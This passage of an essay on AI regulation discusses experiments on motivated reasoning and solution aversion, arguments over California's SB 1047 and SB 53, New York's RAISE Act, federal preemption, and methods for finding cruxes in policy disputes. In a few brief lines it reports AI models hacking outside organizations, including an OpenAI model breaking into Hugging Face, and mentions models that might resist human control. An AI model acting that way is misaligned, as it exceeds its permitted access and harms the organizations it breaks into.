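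A point on one scale isn't equivalent to a point on the other, so the ratio is only a rough comparison. Still, a large change in belief produced a small change in policy views, which is consistent with people needing more than a belief that a problem exists to support a rule. The control group's support for regulation already averaged 42, so some people may have had reasons to support it before they read anything. Others may doubt that regulation helps, regardless of how much electricity AI uses.

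The text about buildings had a much bigger effect on a different policy, raising support for government subsidies for AI-controlled heating and cooling by 15 points. The text described what the technology could do in buildings, which gave readers a reason to think the subsidy would work. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that this overlap between the text and the policy may explain the larger effect. If so, support for a policy may depend more on evidence that it works than on evidence of a problem.

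Random assignment shows that the text changed people's support for regulation, but not that it did so by changing their belief about the environment. The text on electricity also made people about 10 points more pessimistic about AI's effect on humanity, and that pessimism might have changed their support instead.

An experiment with 1,200 Americans tested fearful and hopeful messages about AI's existential risk. The fearful message raised people's estimates of the danger the most, but the hopeful one produced the largest increase in support for regulation in general, probably because it also made people think regulation would be more effective. The fearful message had the clearest effect on support for a six-month pause.

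Policy views can also change when perceived danger doesn't. *Rage Against the Machine* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) reports an experiment with 1,041 working-age adults in Britain. Using generative AI made participants like the technology more and didn't make them feel more at risk, yet their support for progressive social policy rose. Scholars of automation have commonly argued that people who feel more at risk from it want more social protection, but a greater sense of risk can't explain this rise in support.

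Evidence from real events is weaker. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports surveys taken before and after a March 2026 Harvard talk and discussion about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Afterward, the median respondent put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment from unimpeded AI development at 70%, and 96% agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority. But only 89 people completed both surveys, they had chosen to attend a talk about extinction, and there was no comparison group. The 2023 statement also used the phrase "global priority", and its signers later supported different laws.

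The extinction argument may not be the most useful one for campaigners. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) describes message tests with 1,063 people in which existential risk was the least mobilizing theme in every demographic group. Jobs and children were the most mobilizing themes. That finding helps campaigners who would welcome any AI law, but a public worried about jobs may not ask for outside reviews of frontier models, let alone a treaty limiting the size of training runs.

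### Solution aversion

In the survey behind *Understanding support for AI regulation*, 60% of people who thought current rules weren't strict enough were strongly worried about uncontrollable AI, compared with 29% of those who found the rules appropriate. These figures don't show whether the worry came first. Some people may have wanted stricter rules for other reasons and then come to see AI as more threatening, or people who disliked regulation may have talked themselves out of worrying.

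The psychologists Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay named this last possibility solution aversion. It is a form of motivated reasoning, or judging evidence by whether one likes its implications. *Solution Aversion* (Campbell and Kay, 2014) reported four studies. The first three, a mix of surveys and experiments, examined why American Republicans are more skeptical of climate science than Democrats. Campbell and Kay suspected that Republicans objected less to the science than to the remedies that usually come with it, such as taxes and emissions rules.

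A Duke study varied the proposed remedy for climate change while keeping the scientific claim the same. When the remedy was taxation or government regulation, 22% of Republicans agreed that the world would warm as much as climate scientists expect, according to IFLScience. When it was new technology promoted through the free market, 55% agreed. The remedy doesn't affect how much carbon dioxide warms the planet, so it shouldn't have affected the answer. Campbell, one of the researchers, explained in Duke Today's *Duke study sheds light on why conservatives, liberals disagree so vehemently* (2014) that "the cure can be more immediately threatening than the problem."

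The fourth study found the same thing among liberals. According to the Bangor Daily News (2014), liberals were much more concerned about violence by home intruders when they heard that gun control would reduce it than when they heard that gun control would increase it. They may have understated the danger when it counted against gun control, overstated it when it counted in favor, or done both. If people exaggerate problems whose remedies they like, then people who have always wanted to regulate technology companies also have a reason to check whether they are overstating the dangers of AI.

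Campbell and Kay's results also have a more charitable explanation. A reader who learns about climate change from someone proposing a new tax may suspect that person of exaggerating to sell the tax, and sensibly discount the claim. The experiments show that the proposed remedy changed people's answers, but not whether wishful thinking or suspicion caused the change. Campbell and Kay also said that larger samples would give a clearer picture.

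Dan Kahan, a Yale law professor, and his colleagues published a larger experiment in 2015, with 1,500 people in the United States and 1,500 in England. Some participants first read about a proposal for stricter limits on carbon emissions. Others read about geoengineering, the deliberate altering of the climate, for instance by reflecting sunlight away from the Earth. A control group read about something unrelated. Everyone then judged the same scientific findings on climate change.

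People with different cultural outlooks disagreed less about whether the climate science was valid after reading about geoengineering. Kahan's explanation was that people who admire industry and resent restrictions could accept the science more easily once it no longer implied that industry was to blame. The experiment also tested the common worry that hearing of a technical fix makes people stop worrying about the climate, and found that those who read about geoengineering were slightly more concerned about climate change than the control group.

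It is uncertain whether this carries over to AI. Views of climate change have followed party lines in the United States for decades, but Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) start from the observation that AI has not become a strongly polarizing issue in advanced democracies. Lundgren and Tallberg found that left-right ideology hardly affected people's choices among AI rules. If fewer people feel strongly about AI regulation, fewer have that motive to deny the danger. This could change if one party made AI safety its cause.

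To test directly whether solution aversion applies to AI, researchers could give all participants the same evidence of extinction risk, but tell some that the remedy is a worldwide ban and others that it is a research program. If it does apply, people who dislike bans should find the evidence weaker when they are told the remedy is a ban.

### Misreading evidence about AI

The closest experiments on AI come from Germany. In *Motivated reasoning about artificial intelligence in public policy*, Hemesath and Tepe (2025) tested whether people misread simple statistics when they dislike the result, and whether the cause is their attitude to AI or their view of regulation. They ran one study with 1,692 people, about applications for parking permits, and another with 2,464, about self-driving cars and predicting which prisoners will reoffend.

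In the parking study, some people saw these figures on how satisfied applicants were (without the last column):

| Who processed the application | Satisfied | Dissatisfied | Share satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Specialized clerks** | 348 | 98 | 78% |
| **Artificial intelligence** | 202 | 41 | 83% |

Participants were asked whether the clerks or the AI did better. The clerks had more satisfied applicants, which could make them look better at first, but the AI had the higher share. Other participants saw the two rows swapped, so that the clerks did better. A third group saw the same numbers labeled "Municipality A" and "Municipality B", which gave them no reason to prefer either answer. If people who dislike AI get the neutral version right but the AI version wrong, bad arithmetic can't explain their mistake.

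People were about 20 percentage points more likely to find the correct answer when it strongly matched their attitude to AI than people who saw neutral labels, and more than 20 points less likely when it strongly clashed. The results were similar for self-driving cars. For predictions about prisoners, an unwelcome answer made people do worse, but a welcome one didn't make them do better.

People's views on regulation had a weaker and less consistent effect. Wanting stricter regulation of AI made no clear difference to how people read the parking figures. It had a mild effect on how they read the figures about cars, but Hemesath and Tepe advise caution about this result because the same preference also seemed to affect answers slightly when the labels were neutral. When the figures were about prisoners, people whose views on regulation conflicted with the correct answer were up to 15 points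 less likely to find it.

The contrast between the two motives is probably somewhat exaggerated. Hemesath and Tepe measured attitudes to AI with a long, reliable questionnaire. They had planned to measure views on regulation with several questions too, but the answers weren't consistent enough to combine, so they used a single statement. A single question is a noisier measure, which makes an effect look smaller than it is.

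Participants saw randomly assigned labels, so the experiment shows that learning AI was involved changed how they read the numbers. Differences between people who liked AI and people who didn't could be due to some other trait that goes with liking it, because those attitudes weren't randomly assigned. Participants were asked what the figures showed, so distrusting the figures doesn't excuse a wrong answer.

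Nobody can work out the chance that superintelligence kills everyone with a calculator, as they can the right answer to a parking table, so there is more room for motives to influence what people believe about it. But the German results suggest looking at how people feel about AI, rather than at the motive that debates about regulation usually bring up. Someone may dismiss the danger because he likes AI, or exaggerate it because he finds AI creepy, without having thought about regulation at all.

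### Why a motive does not refute a belief

Advocates can use this research to question their opponents' motives, but those motives don't affect how dangerous AI is, even if the accusations are true. An advocate of licensing could say that Rinehart doubts the danger because he hates regulation, and Sacks has already said that Anthropic stokes fear because it wants regulation.

Philosophers call this mistake, rejecting a belief because of where it came from, the genetic fallacy. C. S. Lewis mocked it in the 1940s with an imaginary thinker named Ezekiel Bulver. As a small boy, Bulver heard his father argue, correctly, that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. His mother replied that his father said so only because he was a man. Bulver concluded that he never needed to refute an opponent if he could explain how the opponent came to be wrong.

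The experiments also don't show which individuals were biased. Among Republicans, 78% rejected the scientists' climate forecast when the proposed remedy was regulation, and 45% rejected it when the remedy was a free-market one. If proposing regulation didn't lead anyone to accept the forecast who would otherwise have rejected it, then about 33 of every 78 Republicans who rejected it in the regulation group did so because of the remedy, and the other 45 would have rejected it either way. So telling a Republican skeptic "you only doubt this because you dislike regulation" would have been wrong more often than right, even in an experiment where solution aversion was strong.

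Motives matter when a claim rests on someone's word. Suppose Ana's friend thinks there is a 10% chance that AI is very dangerous, and then an AI company warns that it is. She assumes a company is twice as likely to issue such a warning if the danger is real, so she raises her estimate to about 18%. Later she learns that the company wants rules that would hurt its competitors, and she decides it would have issued the warning whether or not the danger was real. The warning is then no longer evidence of danger, so she should return to 10%. She shouldn't drop to zero, because learning that a source is unreliable isn't evidence that its claim is false.

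The same reasoning applies to a company that lobbies against a bill and plays down the danger. Its reassurance may be worthless, but that doesn't give her a reason to think AI is more dangerous than she did before.

Motives matter much less when other people can check the evidence. Whether an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face doesn't depend on what OpenAI hoped to gain from regulators. The writers in the Breakthrough Journal think the incident shows very little, and they argued about the test and the training, as anyone with that view should.

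## The arguments over California's AI safety bills and federal preemption

California's legislature has passed two bills by State Senator Scott Wiener on catastrophic risk from frontier AI, SB 1047 in 2024 and SB 53 in 2025. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024, and signed SB 53 exactly a year later. Many of the same companies, researchers and trade groups argued over both bills in writing, which allows a rough test of whether people fight over AI regulation because they disagree about the danger. If so, the opponents' letters should mostly deny the danger.

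### What the two bills required

SB 1047 would have applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. According to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), it targeted "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a biological or nuclear weapon and cyberattacks on infrastructure that did at least $500 million in damage.

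Before training such a model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, build a way to shut it down completely, and publish a safety plan. Before releasing it, the developer would have had to test whether it could cause critical harm, and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. The developer could not have released the model if there was an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

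The developer also had to take "reasonable care" to avoid creating such a risk. A court could therefore have found a company's plan inadequate even if the company had followed it. SB 53 has no such duty. It only requires a large developer's safeguards to match its own published plan (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| **Models covered** | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million | Over 10^26 operations, with most duties only for companies with revenue above $500 million |
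| **Safety plan** | Publish it, follow it and take reasonable care | Publish it and follow it |
| **Release** | Forbidden if the risk is unreasonable | Allowed, with a published summary of the risks |
| **Full shutdown** | Developer must be able to do it | No requirement |
| **Outside audits** | Every year | No requirement |
| **Incident reports** | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger |
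| **Overseer** | A new Board of Frontier Models | Existing state offices |

SB 53 kept whistleblower protections and the plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups. It also prohibits developers from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

### The reasons people gave

Anthropic's first letter on SB 1047 is the clearest case of accepting that AI is dangerous while rejecting the proposed regulation. In July 2024 Anthropic (2024) told the legislature that AI would very probably be capable of catastrophic harm in the near future and that companies lacked adequate incentives to prevent it, but it refused to support the bill as written. The bill would have let the state sue a company over an inadequate safety plan before any harm occurred, and Anthropic thought nobody yet knew what an adequate plan looked like. Its own safety policy was less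 than a year old, and applying it to one product launch had revealed many ambiguities. Anthropic thought a state agency with no experience of building frontier models might do worse.

Anthropic proposed that companies write their own plans, that the state punish them for lying about the plans, and that a developer share liability for a catastrophe if a poor plan had contributed to it. Anthropic thought this should appeal to honest skeptics, who could ignore risks they didn't believe in "at their own peril". Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe near zero expects never to pay under the liability rule, so he can accept it without changing his mind.

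OpenAI, by contrast, argued that the bill could slow innovation and drive talent out of the state, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). The company also said that only a clear federal framework would keep the United States ahead of rivals such as China. Wiener replied that OpenAI hadn't criticized a single provision of the bill. Meta complained that the bill threatened to make California unfavorable to AI development, according to a Reuters story in ThePrint. The California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024) also called for a national approach and argued that SB 1047 would not protect Californians from unsafe AI.

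Some opponents represented people with much less money. Mozilla, Hugging Face and EleutherAI, which all support openly released software or models, told Wiener that the bill's definitions were vague and its computing thresholds would become obsolete, according to IAPP's *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill*. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, argued in *Fortune* that the bill would hurt academic research and open-source developers without addressing the harms it was meant to prevent.

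Of the prominent opponents here, only Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, came close to denying the danger. In *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst*, Casado (2024) welcomed the veto. He would regulate only "marginal risk", meaning danger that AI adds to what computers already pose, and he thought the evidence for such risk was still hypothetical. He pointed out that people had called OpenAI's GPT-2 too dangerous to release, yet far more powerful models had since been in use for years with minimal effects on security. AI seemed to him "tremendously safe". He wrote this in December 2024, and the models that hacked outside organizations in 2026 look like the kind of evidence he was asking for.

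Newsom also opposed the bill, but he disagreed with Casado about the danger. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he rejected the views that there was no problem and that the state had no role in solving it. He objected that SB 1047 singled out models by size and cost. Smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, he argued, so the bill could give people a false sense of security while holding back useful innovation.

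Hinton and Bengio accepted the danger and supported the bill, which they considered a light-touch minimum. The table sorts everyone's reasons by whether they involve rejecting the risk premise or one of the bridging premises (stakes, effectiveness, side effects, alternatives and authority).

| Who | Position on SB 1047 | Stated reason | What the reason denies |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic, July 2024** | Opposed as written | The state would probably guess wrong about which safeguards work, and liability would be better | Effectiveness, alternatives |
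| **OpenAI** | Opposed | Federal rules would be better, and the bill would slow innovation | Alternatives, stakes |
| **Meta** | Opposed | California would become a bad place to develop AI | Stakes |
| **Casado, Andreessen Horowitz** | Welcomed the veto | Nobody has shown that AI adds new dangers | The risk premise |
| **California Chamber of Commerce** | Opposed | It wouldn't protect people, and a national approach would be better | Effectiveness, alternatives |
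| **Mozilla, Hugging Face and EleutherAI** | Critical | Vague definitions and thresholds that will go out of date | Effectiveness |
| **Fei-Fei Li** | Opposed | It would hurt universities and open-source work without preventing the harms | Stakes, effectiveness |
| **Newsom** | Vetoed | It targets size instead of danger, breeds false security and curbs innovation | Effectiveness, side effects, stakes |
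| **Hinton and Bengio** | Supported | The risks are severe and the bill is a minimum | Nothing |

Of the eight rows that record opposition or criticism, one includes a denial of the danger. No one in them disputes California's right to regulate AI. OpenAI preferred federal rules, but it argued that they would work better, which is a claim about alternatives rather than authority.

The table records what people were willing to argue, which may differ from what they believe. Meta's complaint about the business climate is consistent with any view of the danger, and even a lobbyist who privately dismisses the risk of extinction would be more likely to persuade a worried legislator by arguing that the bill is badly drafted. The table is therefore weak evidence that Meta accepts the danger. It is much better evidence that Anthropic and Newsom do, because both affirmed the danger when they could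 have said nothing about it.

### Changing sides without changing beliefs

Anthropic took three positions in fourteen months. After the legislature adopted many of its amendments, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom in August that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", though it wasn't certain. The legislature had dropped a planned regulatory division and narrowed the state's power to sue before any harm occurred. In September 2025, Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 outright and praised it for avoiding the previous bill's prescriptive technical mandates. Anthropic announced no new estimate of the danger at any of these points, but its estimate of the costs fell because the bills changed.

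SB 53 is close to what Anthropic asked for in July 2024, down to the 15 days for reporting incidents. But it leaves out the shared liability for catastrophes that Anthropic called the core of its proposal. In its August letter, Anthropic warned that with transparency alone, companies could adopt very weak safety practices and face little more than public disapproval. Critics of SB 53 now have much the same worry, since Zhu found that most of the companies' later revisions weakened their commitments. Anthropic may have been glad to avoid the more expensive half of its proposal, or it may have decided that half was better than nothing, which would fit with its calling SB 53 a foundation to build on.

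The August letter also explains why experts who agree about AI's progress disagree about bills. Fast progress makes rules more urgent, because dangerous abilities may be only one to three years away. It also makes rules harder to write, because the best safeguards keep changing. Someone who becomes more impressed by AI can therefore become more or less supportive of a bill.

Newsom's change is harder to explain by his stated reasons. In *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message* (2025), he credited a report he had commissioned after the veto from experts including Li. But his main complaint about SB 1047 had been that it selected models by their size. SB 53 uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations, and its revenue test narrows the coverage further. If ignoring small models gave the public a false sense of security in 2024, it should have done so in 2025 too.

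At the time, Mowshowitz wrote in *Newsom vetoes SB 1047* that he didn't believe Newsom's explanation for the veto. Newsom had earlier worried about the bill's chilling effect on small developers, but then faulted it for leaving them out. Mowshowitz doubted that Newsom would have been more likely to sign a bill that covered more models. Senator Scott Wiener's office similarly complained that Newsom had criticized the bill in his veto message both for going too far and for not going far enough.

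Newsom could reply that a crude threshold matters less when the duties are light. SB 53 also requires a state department to recommend updates to its definitions every year. But SB 1047 had a similar provision, which would have let a state agency reset the computing threshold from 2027. Newsom most likely signed SB 53 because it required much less of the companies than SB 1047 did.

New evidence may have helped too. According to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025), the experts' report described "growing evidence" for AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. Newsom already accepted the danger when he vetoed SB 1047, but the report may have made him more confident of it. Li opposed SB 1047 and later helped lead the report on which Wiener based SB 53, but her position moved less than this might suggest, because the report endorsed no particular bill.

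OpenAI is a less clear case. It opposed SB 1047, then backed the Illinois law and asked California to make SB 53 stricter. It made that request after one of its own models had hacked into Hugging Face, so it may well have changed its view of the danger as well as its view of the law.

Many groups didn't move at all. The California Chamber of Commerce and the trade associations TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed SB 53. So did the Chamber of Progress, another industry group, which came nearer than most to denying the danger. It complained that developers would spend time on hypothetical risks instead of demonstrable harms, and that "catastrophic risk" covered scenarios that might not reflect what AI can actually do. (It also attacked a $100 million cost threshold that isn't in the final law.)

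SB 53 drew supporters with little else in common. The Senate's list of supporters includes Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, the iron workers' union, the University of California and a group called AI for Animals. An earlier version of the bill passed the Senate 37 to 0.

Anthropic and Newsom are only two cases, and both had commercial or political reasons to change their positions. Still, if their positions depended only on how dangerous they believed AI to be, both should have treated the two bills alike. A change in the bill was enough to change their verdicts, just as Ana would change hers if the licensing law she supports became five times as expensive.

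### New York ends up in nearly the same place

New York's RAISE Act was originally tougher than SB 53, but the final version resembles it. The legislature passed the act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes, and she signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Like SB 53, the act now has thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, and it defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

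Under the version that Salib defended, a developer could have paid fines of $10 million to $30 million. The final maximum is a tenth of that, at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to the New York Governor's Office's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*.

The final law is stricter than SB 53 in some ways. Developers must report serious incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days, and a new office in the state's financial regulator can write further rules. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that large developers must register with the state by January 1, 2027, when the law takes effect, and that a new center at Binghamton University will evaluate AI systems independently. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) notes that the state's attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit in November.

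The changes address most of Frazier's practical objections to the original bill. The final law has smaller fines and a specialized office, borrows many of California's definitions, and doesn't require the outside audits that Illinois will. These changes may not satisfy him, but legislators could make all of them without settling how dangerous AI is. His remaining objection was that the rules should be federal, which New York legislators couldn't resolve by amending the bill.

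### Who should regulate, and whether anyone should

Nearly everyone in the California debate said Congress would be the best body to regulate frontier AI. OpenAI said so when it opposed SB 1047. Wiener agreed that "ideally Congress would handle this". Anthropic wrote in August 2024 that national security issues might in theory be best handled federally, but it feared Congress wouldn't act in time.

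OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed less about who should regulate than about what to do while Congress did nothing. The answer depends partly on how soon Congress would act, and Anthropic's forecast has held up so far. More than two years later, Congress still hasn't passed a law on frontier safety.

Preemption, in which a national law or order overrides state laws, turns this argument into one about who should have the power to regulate AI. It can replace state laws with federal rules or override them without a replacement, so people who want one national standard and people who want none can both support overriding California's laws.

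| Proposal | Effect on state laws | Federal rules for frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| **Senator Ted Cruz's moratorium, 2025** | No enforcement of AI laws for ten years | None |
| **Executive order, December 2025** | Lawsuits, and lost broadband money for states with "onerous" laws | None |
| **White House framework, March 2026** | No state regulation of AI development | A "minimally burdensome" standard, for Congress to write |
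| **Obernolte–Trahan draft, June 2026** | No state laws on how AI is built, for three years | Published safety plans, audits every six months and fines of up to $1 million a day |
| **FRONTIER Act, July 2026** | No new state duties on risk transparency, audits or incident reports | Federal duties in those areas and an emergency power |
| **Trahan's revision, November 2026** | Laws more protective than the federal one survive | A federal minimum |

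The Senate rejected Cruz's proposal 99 to 1, but technology firms kept lobbying for preemption, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026). President Trump then used an executive order to direct the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws.

The authority premise, which nobody in the table used against SB 1047, became central here. Ron DeSantis, Florida's Republican governor, said that "an executive order can't block states" (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, agreed in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* (2025). A person can accept this objection and still want Congress to pass the same preemption as a statute.

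In March 2026, the White House asked Congress to adopt a framework under which states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development" (Los Angeles Times, *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation*, 2026), though they could still enforce general laws against fraud and harm to children. Such a law would probably override most of SB 53 and the RAISE Act, because both regulate AI developers.

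In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, offered federal duties in exchange for a three-year freeze on state laws about building AI. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes their 269-page draft. It was stricter than California's SB 53 in some ways, since it would have required audits and SB 53 does not. The freeze, the audits and the draft's transparency rules would all have expired together unless Congress renewed them. Someone who cared only about reducing catastrophic risk might have accepted that trade.

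The FRONTIER Act, their narrower bill from July, would stop states from adding duties in three areas. On November 19 Trahan went further and proposed "floor preemption", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). A federal floor lets states set stricter rules but not weaker ones, while a ceiling prevents them from setting stricter ones.

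Suppose Congress gave developers 15 days to report an incident. A federal ceiling would override New York's 72-hour deadline, while a federal floor would keep it if 72 hours counts as more protective. Anthropic argued in July 2024 that a 72-hour deadline would distract the people handling the incident. If that is right, the longer deadline protects the public better. Someone would have to decide which deadline is more protective, so a floor leaves room for the same disputes about effectiveness that people had over SB 1047.

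As of early December 2026, no federal statute overrides the state laws on frontier AI. The Federal Trade Commission has proposed a policy statement under which federal regulation would override some state laws, such as Colorado's former AI Act, where the two conflict. Butler's group says the commission has no power to do this. Colorado replaced its AI Act in May, before any court had ruled on challenges from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI.

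Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats in November, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Congress is now more likely to set minimum standards that states can exceed than to limit how strict state laws can be. But 56 votes can't end a Senate filibuster, and Trump can veto any bill that passes, so the states may well act first.

Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that a Utah Republican legislator, the head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association and Butler all agreed at a December 1 panel in Washington that AI needs more oversight. The legislator, Doug Fiefia, would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government and keep fraud, deepfakes and children's safety for the states. This division is close to the White House's.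 But Fiefia objects to a three-year freeze, because "three years is a lifetime in AI", and he plans to reintroduce his Utah bill requiring AI companies to publish safety protocols.

Someone can also support uniform rules without wanting minimal ones. SB 53 itself bars California's cities and counties from making their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

### Money and motives

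The account so far has mostly taken people at their word, and there are good reasons not to. GovTech's *Newsom Signs Hot-Button AI Frontier Bill* reports that some of the industry's largest companies spent millions on a last-minute campaign against SB 53. Butler wrote that AI companies had put hundreds of millions of dollars into political action committees in 2025, though he opposes them and gave no breakdown. One of those committees, Leading the Future, started that year with more than $100 million from backers including Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act.

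On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in 2026 to a group that supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. It also has a commercial interest in SB 53 because, by its own account, the law makes competitors do what it already does. Anthropic argued that without the law, companies would face growing pressure to cut back their safety programs to compete.

Politicians have interests as well. Mowshowitz suspected that Newsom was thinking of lobbyists or a run for president. KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* says SB 1047 had spooked politicians such as Nancy Pelosi, who were nervous about offending big technology companies.

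Lobbying seems to have affected what the laws contain more than whether they passed. The industry also fought SB 53, but Newsom signed it. The Senate rejected Cruz's moratorium almost unanimously, and Bores boasted of defeating "last-ditch attempts from AI oligarchs" to stop his bill. This record doesn't fit very well with the idea that the industry simply bought the outcome. But SB 53 left out the duty of reasonable care that SB 1047 would have imposed, and New York's fines fell by 90%. Those changes could also have come from honest doubts about the bills, and we can't tell which from the final texts.

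Even if Newsom vetoed SB 1047 to please donors, Meta opposed it to save money and Anthropic backed SB 53 to burden its rivals, the disputes wouldn't have been about risk. The table of stated reasons would be mostly false, but a governor who wants donations and a company that wants profits can act the same way whether or not they believe AI might kill everyone. A hidden motive would overturn the result only if it were disbelief in the danger. Some opponents probably do think the danger is imaginary and hide that behind complaints about drafting, but Casado, who had as much money at stake as most, stated his disbelief openly.

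Motives matter to a legislator deciding what to concede. A deal like Obernolte and Trahan's should win over a company that sincerely wants federal rules, but a company that only wants to avoid rules will find another objection. SB 53 lets developers meet its incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent federal rule, if the state approves one. The California Chamber of Commerce had asked for a national approach but opposed the bill anyway. This is only weak evidence of pretext, since the concession covers only incident reports.

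Some of these arguments can be checked without knowing anyone's motives. Matt Schruers, the head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, has an obvious interest in warning about conflicting state laws. His example is that some online safety laws require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they would need to do it, so a company can't easily obey both requirements. The frontier AI laws don't conflict in this way. A developer that reports every serious incident within 72 hours, or sooner in an emergency, and hires the auditor Illinois requires will meet the stricter deadline and the extra duty without breaking California's law. It has to do some extra paperwork and get legal advice, but that is a much weaker reason for overriding the states than a real contradiction would be.

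## How to find the root of a policy dispute

A letter to a legislature shows which reasons someone is willing to give, but the verdict may depend on a different one. A company can list five objections to a bill and still oppose it after amendments remove all five. If the people in a dispute will answer questions, it is better to ask each of them what would change their mind. A crux is a question whose answer would do that, and there is a fairly simple way to look for one:

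1. Fix one specific regime. People who argue about whether to "regulate AI" are often picturing different laws, so they should pick a bill and agree on whom it covers, what it requires and who enforces it.
2. Have each side write down its reasons before hearing the other's.
3. Have each side ask the other, "If you came to share my estimate of the danger, would you change your mind about this law?"
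4. Ask the same thing about each bridging premise (stakes, effectiveness, side effects, alternatives and authority).
5. Wherever the answer is yes, find the break-even point, so that both sides know how far an estimate has to move before the verdict flips.
6. Check whether the remaining disagreement is about a fact, a value or whom to trust.

The question of whether a different view of the danger would change each person's verdict on the law comes early because many disputes over AI policy look like disputes over danger. If both people answer no, they can set the danger aside while they discuss this law, even if one thinks it is a hundred times greater than the other does. If only one answers yes, evidence about the danger could change that person's verdict but not the other's.

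After the last step, the two sides can decide what to do next. If they disagree about a fact, they can look for evidence. If they disagree about values, as John and his mother did over football, they will probably have to bargain or vote. Distrust is harder to classify. Whether a regulator is honest is a question of fact, but much of the evidence comes from the regulator, so a person who distrusts it will discount the evidence too. An inspection by someone else may help more than another report from the regulator.

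### Where the questions come from

Lawyers in the ancient world used a similar list, known as stasis theory. According to *A Modern Theory of Stasis* (2014), Hermagoras of Temnos fully developed it in the second century BCE to identify the vital issue in cases of accusation and defense. *Aristotle on the Analysis of Legal Debates* (Konczol, 2024) gives the later standard set of issues as fact, definition, quality and procedure. A man on trial for murder could say that he never touched the victim (fact), that the death was an accident, not murder (definition), that the victim had attacked him first (quality), or that the court had no right to try him (procedure). The prosecutor needs to know which defense the man is using, because testimony that he struck the victim doesn't help if he already admits it.

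In this scheme, the risk premise is a question of fact and the authority premise is a question of procedure. Cicero's version, which the textbook chapter *Introduction to Stasis Theory* quotes, ends with the question of what we should do about it, and the regulatory conclusion belongs there.

In *Generalizing Stasis Theory for Everyday Use*, the rhetoric scholar Christian Kock (2011) compares public debate to trench warfare, because debaters widen their disagreements by inventing reasons and base motives for the other side. He wants them to use stasis theory to work out whether they disagree about the facts, about which norms apply, or about how much weight each norm deserves. In the argument over invading Iraq, both sides could value democracy and international law but rank them differently. The political theorist John Dryzek calls this agreement on underlying values "normative metaconsensus".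 Something like it probably exists in AI policy, since most people who refuse to delay a cure for aging also care about future generations, and most people who refuse to risk extinction would like their parents to live longer.

Looking for the crux can also help you win a debate. Kock and two colleagues studied televised debates in which audiences voted before and after, and found that debaters who concentrated on a single reason did significantly better than those who offered many.

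The name "crux" comes from a newer method, double crux, developed by CFAR (the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that runs workshops on reasoning). A double crux is a statement that two people disagree about, and each would change their mind about the larger question if they learned they were wrong about it. Suppose one person supports middle school uniforms because they make it harder for rich and poor students to judge each other by their clothes, and the other opposes uniforms and disagrees that they have this effect. If each would switch sides on learning that they were wrong about the effect, that claim is a double crux. CFAR counts finding it as progress already, because the two now agree on what the answer depends on. CFAR also recommends clearing up ambiguous terms at the start and having each person look for cruxes alone before comparing lists, which is why those steps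 come first above.

Double crux is a craft more than a tested technique. Sabien, in *Double Crux*, the version for CFAR's handbook, labels it preliminary and tentative.

The break-even points come from sensitivity analysis, in which engineers and economists change one input to a calculation, hold the others fixed, and see whether the answer changes. The procedure applies the same method to a person's beliefs.

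Researchers can also analyze a dispute without the cooperation of the people in it. The working paper *Why They Disagree*, from the business school INSEAD, separates arguments about AI risk made on Lex Fridman's podcast into definitional, factual, causal and moral premises. The drawback is that researchers can't ask the podcast guests which premise they would give up first.

### A dispute over a licensing law

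Elena and Frank work for the same legislative committee and disagree about a bill that would require a license to release any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. An agency's examiners would test each model and refuse the license if the model could help someone cause mass deaths or might resist human control.

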